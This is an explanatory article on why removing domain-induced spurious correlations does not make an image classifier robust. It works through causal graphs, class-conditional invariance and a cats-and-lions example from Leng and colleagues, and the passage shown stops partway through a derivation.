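# Why removing domain-induced spurious correlations does not by itself yield a robust classifier

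## Background: domains, spurious correlations and what "robust" means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lion". A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels people have given a large collection of pictures. Such classifiers often do well on pictures that resemble the training collection and much worse on pictures from other sources. Domain generalisation is the part of machine learning that tries to close this gap. A popular approach is to train on data from several sources and suppress whatever changes from one source to the next. Leng, Tang and Bian (2022), in *Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains*, argued that this leaves part of the problem unsolved.

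### Training on the average

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). "Risk" is the statistician's word for expected loss, the loss being a number that measures how bad a prediction is. "Empirical" means that the average runs over the data at hand. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, write the quantity to minimise as

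$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \hat P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ training pictures, $y_i$ is its correct label, $\theta$ stands for the internal numbers, and $\hat P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A picture adds nothing to the sum if the classifier is certain and right. It adds about 0.7 if the correct label gets even odds, and about 4.6 if it gets one chance in a hundred.

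Training minimizes the average loss, and rare mistakes add little to it. Suppose a classifier assigns probability 1 to the correct label on 990 pictures out of 1,000 and probability 0.01 on the other ten. The average loss is still below 0.05. If those ten pictures have something in common, the classifier has a systematic fault that barely raises the training loss.

The theory behind ERM assumes that new pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) explains that under this assumption, some learning algorithms provably approach the lowest achievable risk as the amount of data grows. This guarantee does not hold without the assumption, and according to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), ERM offers no protection when the environment where a model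 is used differs from the one where it was trained.

In a modern classifier, a feature extractor turns the picture $x$ into a list of numbers called the representation, $\Phi(x)$, and a smaller component then predicts the label from that list. Many domain generalisation methods try to control what information about the picture the representation contains.

### Domains

A domain is a labelled source or condition of data, such as a hospital, a camera location or a type of background. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing classifiers under realistic changes, treats each domain $d$ as a separate distribution $P_d$. One dataset's task is to spot tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals, and another's is to name the animal in wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps. Each training example includes an input, a label and a domain, so the hospital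 or camera that produced it is known during training.

Domain generalisation means training a classifier on several domains, such as five hospitals, so that it also works on domains it has not seen, such as a sixth. The unseen domains must resemble the training domains for the task to be feasible. Unsupervised domain adaptation, a related field, allows some access to the target domain beforehand, whereas domain generalisation allows none. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) still call generalisation to unknown domains a major challenge.

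### Spurious correlations

Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can score well by using the ground to tell them apart. It then tends to label a cow on yellow ground a camel. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, discuss this case and a medical one, in which a pneumonia detector used a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the position helped predict the disease.

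In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or from a third variable that causes both. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. In a first sample of 65 papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not generalise, because a human would not use it, or because using it could do harm. A correlation can be spurious by one of these definitions and not by another. For example, the moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between brightness and tide is spurious in the statistical sense, but brightness still reliably predicts the tide.

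For domain generalisation the test that matters is whether the link lasts. A spurious correlation, in this sense, is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can fail in deployment. Leng and colleagues use the term in much this way, for misleading rules that work on most training examples and break down on data from other distributions. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a stricter version. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part and require

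$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

Here $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". So in training the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and in deployment that information is gone.

ERM does not distinguish between the two parts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives several reasons why training often settles on the wrong one. The labels identify which pictures show a waterbird, but not which features make it a waterbird. The misleading feature is often easier to learn, and the proper feature is sometimes noisier. The same survey stresses that the task determines what is spurious. The water behind a bird is a distraction for classifying the bird by its own characteristics,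 but it is the right evidence for classifying it by habitat.

Researchers usually group all misleading features together. For example, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists background, texture and secondary objects as nonessential features of an input. The argument of Leng and colleagues depends on distinguishing these features, since a background belongs to the scene and a texture may belong to the animal.

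### Reading independence off a graph

The sorting uses a structural causal model, which is a graph with equations that says which variables produce which others. In the general form that Schölkopf and colleagues give, each variable gets its value from an assignment

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are its parents (the variables with an arrow into it), $f_i$ is a fixed function, and $U_i$ is a noise term for everything the graph leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another. The sign := gives the equation a direction: forcing a parent to a new value can change the child, while forcing the child leaves the parent alone.

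A three-node example shows how such a graph determines which variables carry information about which. Stork numbers predict birth rates across European countries. Suppose that economic development drives both, which gives the graph storks ← development → births. Storks and births are then independent given development, because among countries at the same level of development, the remaining variation in stork numbers is noise unrelated to births.

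A chain behaves the same way. If rain affects skidding only by wetting the road (rain → wet road → skidding), a driver who knows that the road is wet learns nothing more about the risk of skidding from hearing that it rained. Knowing the middle variable has the opposite effect when that variable is a collider, a node where two arrows meet, because it links two causes that were independent before. Rain and a garden sprinkler may be unrelated, but someone who finds the lawn wet and learns that the sprinkler was off will conclude that it rained. A photograph is also a collider, since the animal and the background both shape its pixels.

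The d-separation rule extends this to graphs of any size. It considers every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A chain or fork blocks the path if its middle node is known. A collider blocks the path as long as the collider and everything downstream of it remain unknown. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given what is known. These independences follow from the graph but don't determine it, since reversing both arrows of a chain changes the causal relationships and leaves the independences exactly the same.

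Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, apply d-separation to a graph of how pictures and labels arise. They read off that the label $Y$ is independent of the domain $D$ given the causal features $X_c$, the features that fix the label:

$$Y \perp D \mid X_c$$

Anyone who knew $X_c$ could ignore where the picture came from. But nobody observes $X_c$ directly, so in practice we have to find a representation that captures it and little else.

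### Cats and lions

Leng and colleagues make their point with a small invented task, telling cats from lions. The domain is the background. Most of the cats are silver British shorthairs, which look white, and a few are golden ones, which look tan. All the lions are tan. Most cats are indoors and most lions are on grassland. The simulated dataset has twelve examples:

| Number | Label | Body colour | Background | Mane | Face |
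|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cat | white | indoors | no | short |
| 1 | cat | white | grassland | no | short |
| 1 | cat | tan | indoors | no | short |
| 1 | cat | tan | grassland | no | short |
| 2 | lion | tan | grassland | no | long |
| 1 | lion | tan | indoors | no | long |
| 1 | lion | tan | indoors | yes | short |
| 2 | lion | tan | grassland | yes | long |

The proper rule is "lion if it has a mane or a long face", which gets all twelve right. It needs both features. The mane alone gets nine, because half the lions have no mane. The face alone gets eleven, because the mane can throw off the measurement of the face and one maned lion counts as short-faced. The rule "tan means lion" fails only on the tan cats and gets ten, so colour alone beats the mane alone but not the face alone. "Grassland means lion" gets eight.

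Leng and colleagues treat the link between colour and label as independent of the background. This is only roughly true in the twelve examples, where one in four indoor cats is tan, compared with one in two grassland cats. The argument depends on the idealised case, in which tan cats are equally rare on both backgrounds.

The example also shows why the wider definition of a spurious correlation is the useful one here. Mane and face together determine the label, so colour adds no further information, and the strict condition of Tanaka and colleagues is not met even in training. A classifier can still come to rely on colour, because one feature that is easy to learn may predict the label nearly as well as two that are harder to learn.

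### Robust to what?

A classifier is robust only to some set of shifts, meaning changes between the training data and the data it meets in use. Some methods make this set explicit. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* describes a setting $r$ that fixes how far the new distribution may depart from the old one. If $r$ is small, the real change may fall outside the protected range, and if it is large, the classifier becomes more conservative. Robustness to one shift also does not imply robustness to another. Koh and colleagues point to models that withstand corrupted images but not a change of dataset, and to a method that helped on a standard image dataset but consistently hurt performance on satellite imagery.

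Two kinds of shift matter in the cats and lions example. One is a new domain, such as animals photographed in snow. The background rule doesn't cover snow, while the colour rule is as accurate there as before if the same share of cats is tan. The other is a change in the mix of subtypes within a class, such as more tan cats on the familiar backgrounds. With equal numbers of cats and lions, and a share $t$ of the cats tan, the colour rule has accuracy $1 - t/2$. Its accuracy is 83% at the training share of one third, and falls to chance level, 50%, if every cat is tan.

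A changed mix is usually called subpopulation shift, but definitions differ. Koh and colleagues define the subpopulations as domains that all appear in training, with only their proportions changing. Tan cats are not a subpopulation in this sense, because the domain label records the background and not the coat. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the subpopulations, or groups, by combining the class with any attribute, whether or not the training data record it. If $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$, the training data are a mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the data in use are another mixture $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, with weights $\beta_g$ that nobody knows in advance. Guarding against every possible set of weights means minimising the loss on the worst group, since the most damaging mixture puts all its weight there. Robustness is therefore commonly measured by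 worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For the colour rule that group is the tan cats, and its accuracy on them is zero however few of them there are.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same analysis outside image recognition, to AI agents that choose between searching the web and running code. In training, a formatting cue accompanies factual questions, which usually call for a search. When the cue appears on a mathematics question, the agent searches even though the problem needs code.

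In practice the two shifts often occur together, as when a new hospital brings both a new scanner and a different mix of patients. Some authors don't distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues count any distribution over pictures and labels as a domain, so for them a collection with more tan cats is a new domain. The argument of Leng and colleagues needs a narrower definition, in which domains are labeled in the training data.

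In *Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with A Large Number of Domains*, Leng, Bian and Tang claim that removing every correlation the domain induces is not enough to make a classifier robust. A property of the object itself, such as body colour, can predict the label in every training domain and still mislead the classifier when the mix of objects changes. They published the claim in July 2022 and restated it in a later workshop version.

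Class-conditional invariance is a popular requirement that $\Phi$ have the same distribution in every domain within each class. Mahajan and colleagues had already shown that this is insufficient when the causal features vary across domains within a class. Leng and colleagues add that it is insufficient even when those features do not vary.

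## The causal graph that separates domain-side from object-side features

Leng and colleagues treat the background of a photograph and the body colour of the animal in it as two different kinds of misleading feature. Their graph builds on two earlier ones, one that groups body colour with the misleading features and another that groups it with the reliable ones.

### Core and style features

*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) divides the features behind an image into core features and style features. Within a class, the distribution of core features stays much the same across domains, while the distribution of style features can change. Examples of style features include rotation, image quality and brightness, but also the hair colour and posture of the person in the picture.

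In this model nobody has recorded the domain. Some pictures carry an identifier instead, written ID, which is the same for all pictures of one person or thing. The equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
Y &:= k_y(D, \varepsilon_Y) \\
\mathrm{ID} &:= k_{\mathrm{id}}(Y, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{ID}}) \\
X^{\mathrm{core}} &:= k_{\mathrm{core}}(Y, \mathrm{ID}) \\
X^{\mathrm{style}} &:= k_{\mathrm{style}}(Y, \mathrm{ID}, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{style}}) + \Delta \\
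X &:= k_x(X^{\mathrm{core}}, X^{\mathrm{style}})
\end{aligned}
$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. The domain $D$ affects how common each class $Y$ is, and the class affects which individuals appear. Class and individual together fix the core features. That line has no noise term, so all pictures of one individual share the same core features. Style also depends on the class and the individual, but noise and an outside disturbance $\Delta$ affect it too, and $\Delta$ can have a different distribution in each domain. Core and style together produce the pixels $X$.

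Style can therefore be a property of the animal itself and can correlate with the class. It counts as style because outside influences can change it without changing the class or the individual.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen accept that the division depends on circumstances. They ask whether being grey is integral to being an elephant, or whether an elephant of another colour is still an elephant. They tested the second view in an experiment named after Elmer, the patchwork elephant, by training networks to tell elephants from horses. The 1,850 training pictures included grey copies of 250 elephant photographs. An ordinary network misclassified 24% of new pictures in natural colours, and just over half when the researchers turned the horses grey and the elephants reddish brown. They then trained a network with a penalty for giving different answers to an elephant photograph and its grey copy.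 It misclassified about 30% of the pictures in both test sets, so it did somewhat worse than the ordinary network on natural colours but hardly depended on colour.

The pairs of pictures made this possible because each pair showed the same elephant in two slightly different colourings. Without the pairs, greyness and a trunk are both features that elephants have and most horses lack.

### Objects and domains

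Mahajan and colleagues extended this model to several domains with known labels. In their graph an object $o$ takes the place of the identifier:

$$
\begin{aligned}
o &:= g_o(y_{\mathrm{true}}, \varepsilon_o, \varepsilon_{od}) \\
x_c &:= g_{xc}(o) \\
x_a &:= g_{xa}(d, o, \varepsilon_{xa}) \\
x &:= g_x(x_c, x_a, \varepsilon_x) \\
y &:= h(x_c, \varepsilon_y)
\end{aligned}
$$

In a photograph of a cat indoors, the true class, "cat", makes some objects likely and others impossible. The arrow from $y_{\mathrm{true}}$ to $o$ represents this dependence. The particular cat determines the causal features $x_c$ without noise, and the domain $d$ produces the features $x_a$, such as the furniture behind the cat. Both sets of features shape the pixels $x$. A person looks at the causal features to assign the label $y$, and $\varepsilon_y$ represents the mistakes they sometimes make.

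The arrow from $o$ to $x_a$ is optional. It is needed if $x_a$ describes how a tilted digit looks, which depends on both the digit and the angle, but not if $x_a$ records only the angle. The independences that Mahajan and colleagues derive hold in both cases.

The graph has two label variables because researchers disagree about the direction of the arrow between label and picture. Some, including Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, treat the class as a cause of the picture, which fits a photographer sent out to take pictures of cats. Others treat the picture as a cause of the label, which fits a worker who labels existing photographs. The graph covers both cases by placing $y_{\mathrm{true}}$ at the start and $y$ at the end.

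Object and domain may be correlated through the noise term $\varepsilon_{od}$, but the graph has no arrow between them because neither has to cause the other. Mahajan and colleagues give two reasons to expect such a correlation even within a class. People write the same digit in different shapes, so two collections of handwriting can contain different kinds of sevens. Patients also differ in build, so pneumonia patients at two hospitals can have different body types. The causal features then vary with the domain within a class, which is when class-conditional invariance falls short.

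Body colour has no obvious node of its own in this graph. A silver British shorthair is white on both the sofa and the lawn. Its colour depends on the object and stays the same when the domain changes, whereas $x_a$ is for features that the domain helps to produce. Colour therefore belongs to $x_c$, with the mane and the face, among the features that Mahajan and colleagues call stable.

The data cannot correct this. Mahajan and colleagues prove that $x_c$ is unidentifiable, meaning that different choices of $x_c$ can produce the same data, even if someone records the object behind every picture. In their example, $y = o$ and $x = o + o \cdot d$, and any invertible function of $o$ can serve as the causal feature. Colour can likewise be included in $x_c$ but not used by the labelling rule $h$, or it can be left out of $x_c$ and affect the pixels through $x_a$, which may depend on the object.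 Both versions fit the same observations.

### Splitting the object side

Leng and colleagues give colour a node of its own. They divide the features of a picture into a domain side and an object side, and divide the object side again into causal features and spurious ones. In the notation of the previous equations, their division can be written as

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_c &:= g_c(o), \qquad x_{\mathrm{obj}} := g_{\mathrm{obj}}(o), \qquad x_{\mathrm{dom}} := g_{\mathrm{dom}}(d, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{dom}}) \\
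x &:= g_x(x_c, x_{\mathrm{obj}}, x_{\mathrm{dom}}, \varepsilon_x), \qquad y := h(x_c, \varepsilon_y)
\end{aligned}
$$

No arrow runs from $x_{\mathrm{obj}}$ to $y$, but the two are still correlated because they share the ancestor $o$. The path $x_{\mathrm{obj}} \leftarrow o \rightarrow x_c \rightarrow y$ does not pass through the domain, and it is open until $x_c$ is known.

The three graphs sort the features of the cats and lions as follows:

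| Graph | Mane and face | Body colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen | core | style | style |
| Mahajan and colleagues | $x_c$ | $x_c$, if each animal is one object | $x_a$ |
| Leng and colleagues | $X_c$ | $X_{\mathrm{obj}}$ | $X_{\mathrm{dom}}$ |

Leng and colleagues' 2022 paper gives misleading object features, such as an animal's colour, a separate node in the causal graph, in a setting where domain labels are known and training relies on them. They describe the paper as the first, to their knowledge, to consider the object side in domain generalisation, which is true only in this narrow sense. The Elmer experiment had dealt with an animal's misleading colour five years earlier, although without domain labels.

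The table includes the condition "if each animal is one object" because the two later papers use "object" differently. Leng and colleagues use it to mean the pictured thing, such as the cat or lion, as opposed to its surroundings. Mahajan and colleagues define an object as a set of inputs that share the same causal features. Their examples are photographs of one person from several viewpoints, and copies of one picture with the rotation, colour or background changed.

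These examples differ on whether colour varies within an object. If an object is one animal photographed in several places, its colour never changes. If an object is everything with the same causal features, all short-faced cats without a mane form one object, which includes both white and tan cats. Colour also varies when an object includes recoloured copies, as with the elephants. Leng and colleagues describe the objects of Mahajan and colleagues as clusters of similar inputs within a class, and a measure of similarity would probably put white cats and tan cats in separate clusters. Whether a method that matches inputs by object detects that colour is misleading therefore depends on which inputs it counts as the same object.

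### How a property of the object comes to predict the label

In the cats and lions example the link comes from the mix of breeds among the cats. With equal numbers of cats and lions, and a share $t$ of the cats tan, the probability that a tan animal is a lion is

$$P(\text{lion} \mid \text{tan}) = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

This is 75% at the training share of one third and 50% if every cat is tan. In the equations of Mahajan and colleagues, a change of breeds changes the distribution of $\varepsilon_o$, the noise that determines which cat appears. All the functions stay the same, including the labelling rule. The causal features of cats also stay the same, since both breeds have short faces and no mane, whereas in the case of the varying sevens the causal features themselves change.

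Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen report that earlier systems for predicting a person's gender from a picture of the iris relied largely on mascara, which was visible because the software that cut out the iris left in parts of the eyelashes. Their accuracy dropped on pictures of people without cosmetics. Mascara is on the person, so changing the camera or background would not have revealed the problem.

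Data selection can also create a link. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen did this deliberately with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their training pictures showed mostly men with glasses and women without. A network trained to tell men from women had an error of 2% on new pictures chosen in the same way, but 38.5% on a second test set in which every woman wore glasses and no man did. This kind of selection is a collider because gender and glasses both affect whether a picture is included, so the two are related among the selected pictures even if they are unrelated in the population.

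A third possibility is that a common cause links the label to the misleading feature. In another experiment by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, a network had to classify stick figures as adults or children. Height was the core feature, and movement was the misleading one. The assumed common cause was the place of observation, because some places have mostly children playing and others have mostly adults standing still. The network had an error of 3% when this pattern held and 41% when the researchers reversed it.

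The origin of the link matters for domain generalisation because it affects what we can learn from the domain labels. If the domain labels in the stick-figure data recorded the place, movement would visibly change from one domain to the next. But if someone selects data by the same rule in every domain, the resulting link looks the same everywhere, so comparing domains does not reveal it.

### Where the domain side ends

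The stick figures raise a difficulty for the division into two sides. Movement is a property of the person, yet it comes from the place. One can class a feature by where it lies in the picture, or by whether it varies with the domain labels within a class, and these two tests can disagree:

| | Varies with the domain labels | Does not vary with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Lies in the pictured thing** | angle of a rotated digit | body colour of the cats |
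| **Lies in the surroundings or the whole picture** | sofa or grass behind the animal | downward shift of a chest X-ray |

The digits come from Rotated MNIST, a standard test set in which researchers rotate handwritten digits and treat each angle as a domain. The angle is a property of the digit, since the images have no scenery. It therefore belongs to the object side by location, but it is the domain by definition. Leng and colleagues count the angle as a domain feature in their experiments on this dataset. In their cats and lions example the two tests agree, so the example does not show which one they mean.

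The X-rays come from an experiment by Mahajan and colleagues on detecting pneumonia in chest images from three sources. The researchers shifted every image without pneumonia downwards in the training domains but shifted none in the test domain. The shift is not part of the patient's body, so by location it is not on the object side. But within each class it is the same in every training domain, like the idealised coat colour. An ordinary classifier reached about 80% accuracy on its two training sources and 55.1% on the third, RSNA. The missing shift does not account for the whole drop, because the sources also differ in other ways, and a classifier trained on RSNA itself reached only 73.8%.

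Leng and colleagues' argument depends on sorting features by whether they vary with the domain label within a class. A typical domain generalisation method has no information about where the animal ends and the background begins. If it suppresses whatever varies with the domain within a class, it will act on the digit's angle and leave the shift of the X-rays alone. It will also leave body colour alone, because that does not vary with the domain either, and the colour's position inside the animal's outline is irrelevant. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) draws the line this way, between inter-domain and intra-domain factors.

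The result of the test by labels is a matter of degree, since colour varies a little with the domain even among the twelve cats and lions. The result also depends on what someone chose to record as the domain. If the domain labels gave the breeder instead of the background, coat colour might vary strongly with them, and the presence of a sofa might not vary at all.

Several later models have no node for a misleading feature that stays the same across domains. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a graph in which the object produces the causal features and the domain produces the non-causal ones. This makes every feature that comes from the object causal by assumption, including coat colour. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) separates causal from spurious features, but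 it assumes that the distribution of spurious features within a class varies across domains, which is not true of the idealised coat colour.

Dividing features into more groups does not help if the division still does not separate features that fix the label from those that merely predict it. *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2023) sorts hidden features into four groups, according to whether they are specific to a domain and whether they are relevant to the label. Texture is its example of a feature that is both. Coat colour and the mane would both count as relevant to the label and not specific to a domain, so the scheme would put them in the same group.

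The term "domain-specific" can also be confusing. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) lists colour, like background, as a domain-specific feature, but it also notes that some categories of object often keep one colour, mostly white, across domains. For those categories, colour is not specific to a domain.

### A parallel graph for object detection

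An object detector has to find the things in a picture as well as name them. In 2024, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Unbiased Faster R-CNN for Single-source Domain Generalized Object Detection*, drew a graph for this task that also recognises misleading features on both sides. They trained a detector on street scenes taken on clear days and tested it at night, in fog and in rain. In their graph the scene $D$ and the objects $O$ together produce the image. The objects also produce causal features $Z_C$, such as shape, which determine the label. Scene and objects jointly produce the non-causal features $Z_V$:

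$$O \rightarrow X \leftarrow D, \qquad O \rightarrow Z_C \rightarrow Y, \qquad O \rightarrow Z_V \leftarrow D$$

Liu and colleagues distinguish two sources of error within $Z_V$, which they call scene confounders and object attribute confounders. (A confounder is normally a common cause of two variables, but here the word means any misleading influence.) Scene confounders are the context around an object, which draws the detector's attention away from the object itself. Object attribute confounders are properties such as the object's colour or the angle of view. They distort what the detector learns about the category, for instance if most of the cars in the training pictures have the same colour.

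These two kinds correspond closely to $X_{\mathrm{dom}}$ and $X_{\mathrm{obj}}$, but Liu and colleagues separate them by location in the image, because with a single training domain there are no domain labels to compare. They cut out each object with a segmentation model, a program that traces the outlines of things in a picture. Then they alter the objects and the background separately by blurring them, changing their colours, erasing parts or turning them grey. Another difference is that their non-causal features may depend on both scene and object. For example, a red car looks different under a street lamp, so its apparent colour is an attribute of the car that also changes with the domain.

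In clear night scenes, the detector improved on earlier results by 3.9 points of mean average precision, the usual accuracy metric for detectors. This gain is for the complete system, which addresses both kinds of confounder, so it does not show how much the object attributes contributed.

### From the data to the classifier

All the graphs so far describe how images and labels arise, with arrows running from features to pixels. In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) object that these graphs don't describe what a model learns, because a classifier computes features from pixels. They propose a separate graph for learning, $C \leftarrow X \rightarrow S$, in which the model extracts both an invariant feature $C$ and a spurious feature $S$ from the image $X$. Their example is ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which $C$ is the shape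 of the digit and $S$ its colour. Shape determines the label $Y$, and the graph still has to show how colour is linked to the label.

Qin and colleagues consider two explanations for the link between colour and label. It could come from a fork, $S \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$, in which a hidden rule $L$ sets both. Or it could come from a collider, $S \rightarrow E \leftarrow Y$, because training uses both the extracted features and the true label to shape the model's internal representation $E$. Conditioning on $E$ then correlates colour and label, just as knowing that the grass is wet correlates the sprinkler and the rain.

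They conclude that the link is a collider. If it were a fork, they argue, it would not interfere with the relation between shape and label, and a model should generalise. But an ordinary classifier trained on data in which 90% of the zeros were red and 90% of the ones were green failed on evenly coloured digits. This inference is weak because their theorem is about a model that has already isolated the shape. The failure shows that ordinary training did not isolate it, which could happen with either a fork or a collider. Their own account of the biased digits also includes a rule that pairs colours with labels, and such a rule is a common cause, which makes the link a fork.

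The second piece of evidence for the collider graph is a method derived from it, which gives more weight to examples whose shape is unusual for their colour. Adding it to two existing methods raised average accuracy over six datasets from 72.3% to 73.4% for one and from 74.0% to 74.8% for the other. Gains this small do little to show which graph is right.

The general objection is still sound, and it applies to Leng and colleagues. Their graph implies that coat colour is visible in the picture and correlated with the label, but not that a trained classifier will use it. A classifier that had learned to look only at manes and faces would perform just as well when the mix of breeds changed. Predicting a failure therefore requires a further premise about training. Leng and colleagues state this premise separately, saying that a classifier trained with ERM may rely on a correlation that is easy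 to find and holds for most of the data.

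## Why the object-side correlation survives when domain effects are removed

In symbols, class-conditional invariance is the requirement

$$\Phi(X) \perp D \mid Y$$

For the cats and lions, the condition requires the features of indoor cats and grassland cats to have the same distribution, and likewise for lions. Mahajan et al. and Leng et al. each found a different way for a misleading feature to satisfy this condition.

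### When the causal feature varies between domains

The example of Mahajan and colleagues has two observed numbers, which depend on two hidden ones:

$$x_1 = x_c + \alpha_d, \qquad x_2 = \alpha_d$$

The causal feature $x_c$ fixes the label, which is 1 if $x_c \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The offset $\alpha_d$ is constant within a domain. One can picture $x_1$ as the reading of an instrument that has a different zero point in each hospital, and $x_2$ as a separate record of that zero point. Within each class $x_c$ has a uniform distribution, but its range differs between the training domains:

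| | Offset $\alpha_d$ | $x_c$ in class 0 | $x_c$ in class 1 | $x_1$ in class 0 | $x_1$ in class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Training domain 2 | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Test domain | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

The offsets exactly cancel the differences in $x_c$, so $x_1$ satisfies the requirement. A classifier that predicts class 1 whenever $x_1 \ge 1.5$ gets every training example right. In the test domain the offset is 0, so $x_1$ equals $x_c$, and three quarters of class 1 falls below 1.5 along with all of class 0. The classifier is then right on all of class 0 but only a quarter of class 1, or 62.5% overall if the classes are equally common. Any other cutoff between 1 and 2 is also perfect in training, but test accuracy falls from 75% to 50% as the cutoff rises.

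The difference $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $x_c$, and a cutoff at 0 then gives 100% accuracy in all three domains. But $x_c$ violates the requirement, because its values for class 1 range from 1 to 3 in one training domain and from 0 to 2 in the other. A method that strictly enforced the requirement could not use $x_c$ as its representation, but it could use the sign of $x_c$, which is the label and so is constant within each class. The requirement therefore permits a correct solution, but it also permits $x_1$, and both classify the training data perfectly.

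In the causal graph, the violation arises because conditioning on the class does not block the path from $x_c$ through the object to the domain. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) reached a similar result with a more general graph in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They found that when the causal features correlate with the domain, the only valid independence requirements compare examples within a single domain.

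### A guarantee about domain features only

Mahajan and colleagues also considered the friendlier case in which $P(X_c \mid Y)$ is the same in every domain. Their Proposition 1 states that class-conditional invariance then yields a "generalizable classifier", and it makes this precise with an equation:

$$H(d \mid x_c) = H(d \mid \Phi, x_c)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The equation means that the representation contains no information about the domain beyond what the causal features already provide. The proof concludes that $\Phi$ depends on $x_c$ and on no other feature *that changes with the domain*.

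That qualification allows a representation to rely on body colour. If tan cats are equally rare on both backgrounds, a cat's colour doesn't help predict its background. The equation then holds for a representation that contains only colour, but a classifier built on that representation fails when the mix of breeds changes. A representation can therefore satisfy the equation and be called "generalizable" without generalizing to such changes.

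An experiment in the same paper shows class-conditional methods failing even though the causal feature stays the same across domains. The causal "slab" feature contains seven bands between −1 and 1 that alternate between the classes, and this pattern matches the label 90% of the time in every domain. The other feature is linear, positive for one class and negative for the other. It is perfectly reliable in one training domain, pure noise for 10% of the examples in the second, and pure noise for all examples in the test domain. Three methods that encourage class-conditional invariance scored 55.9%, 58.9% and 64.7% on the test domain, against 57.6% for ordinary training. A method given information about which examples shared a band reached 77.8%.

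Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the network learns the linear feature first because it is simple, then keeps it because a slight shift makes it satisfy the requirement. The match can only be approximate, because the noisy values have the same distribution in both classes. A representation of the linear feature would match exactly across the training domains only if it made the noisy values look like the clean values of each class, and then it could not distinguish the classes. An approximate match can be enough, however, because these methods only penalise violations and the noise affects one training example in twenty. The slab experiment therefore shows that a domain-dependent feature can survive when the requirement is weakly enforced. Body colour is a harder case because it can survive even perfect enforcement.

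### Why body colour satisfies the requirement

Leng and colleagues present their claim as Proposition 2 and support it with their causal graph and the example of cats and lions. They give no formal proof, but a derivation takes only a few lines.

Assume that within each class the mix of objects is the same in every training domain, so that $P(O \mid Y, D) = P(O \mid Y)$. In their graph the causal features and the object-side spurious feature are both functions of the object. Each of them therefore has a constant distribution within a class:

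$$P(X_c \mid Y, D) = P(X_c \mid Y), \qquad P(X_{\mathrm{obj}} \mid Y, D) = P(X_{\mathrm{obj}} \mid Y)$$

The equation on the right is class-conditional invariance for $\Phi = X_{\mathrm{obj}}$. The same reasoning applies to every other function of the object, including any mixture of colour, mane and face.

The assumption about the mix of objects is stronger than Leng and colleagues' stated assumption that the causal features are consistent across domains. Cats could have short faces and no mane in every domain, while tan coats were common on grassland and rare indoors. Colour would then violate the requirement, and a method that enforced it would suppress colour. The proposition therefore also needs the distribution of colour within each class to be the same in every domain.

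Colour can also satisfy the requirement of invariant prediction, that the best prediction from $\Phi$ be the same in every domain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ for an animal of colour $v$ in domain $d$ is

$$P(y \mid v, d) = \frac{P(v \mid y)\,P(y \mid d)}{\sum_{y'} P(v \mid y')\,P(y' \mid d)}$$

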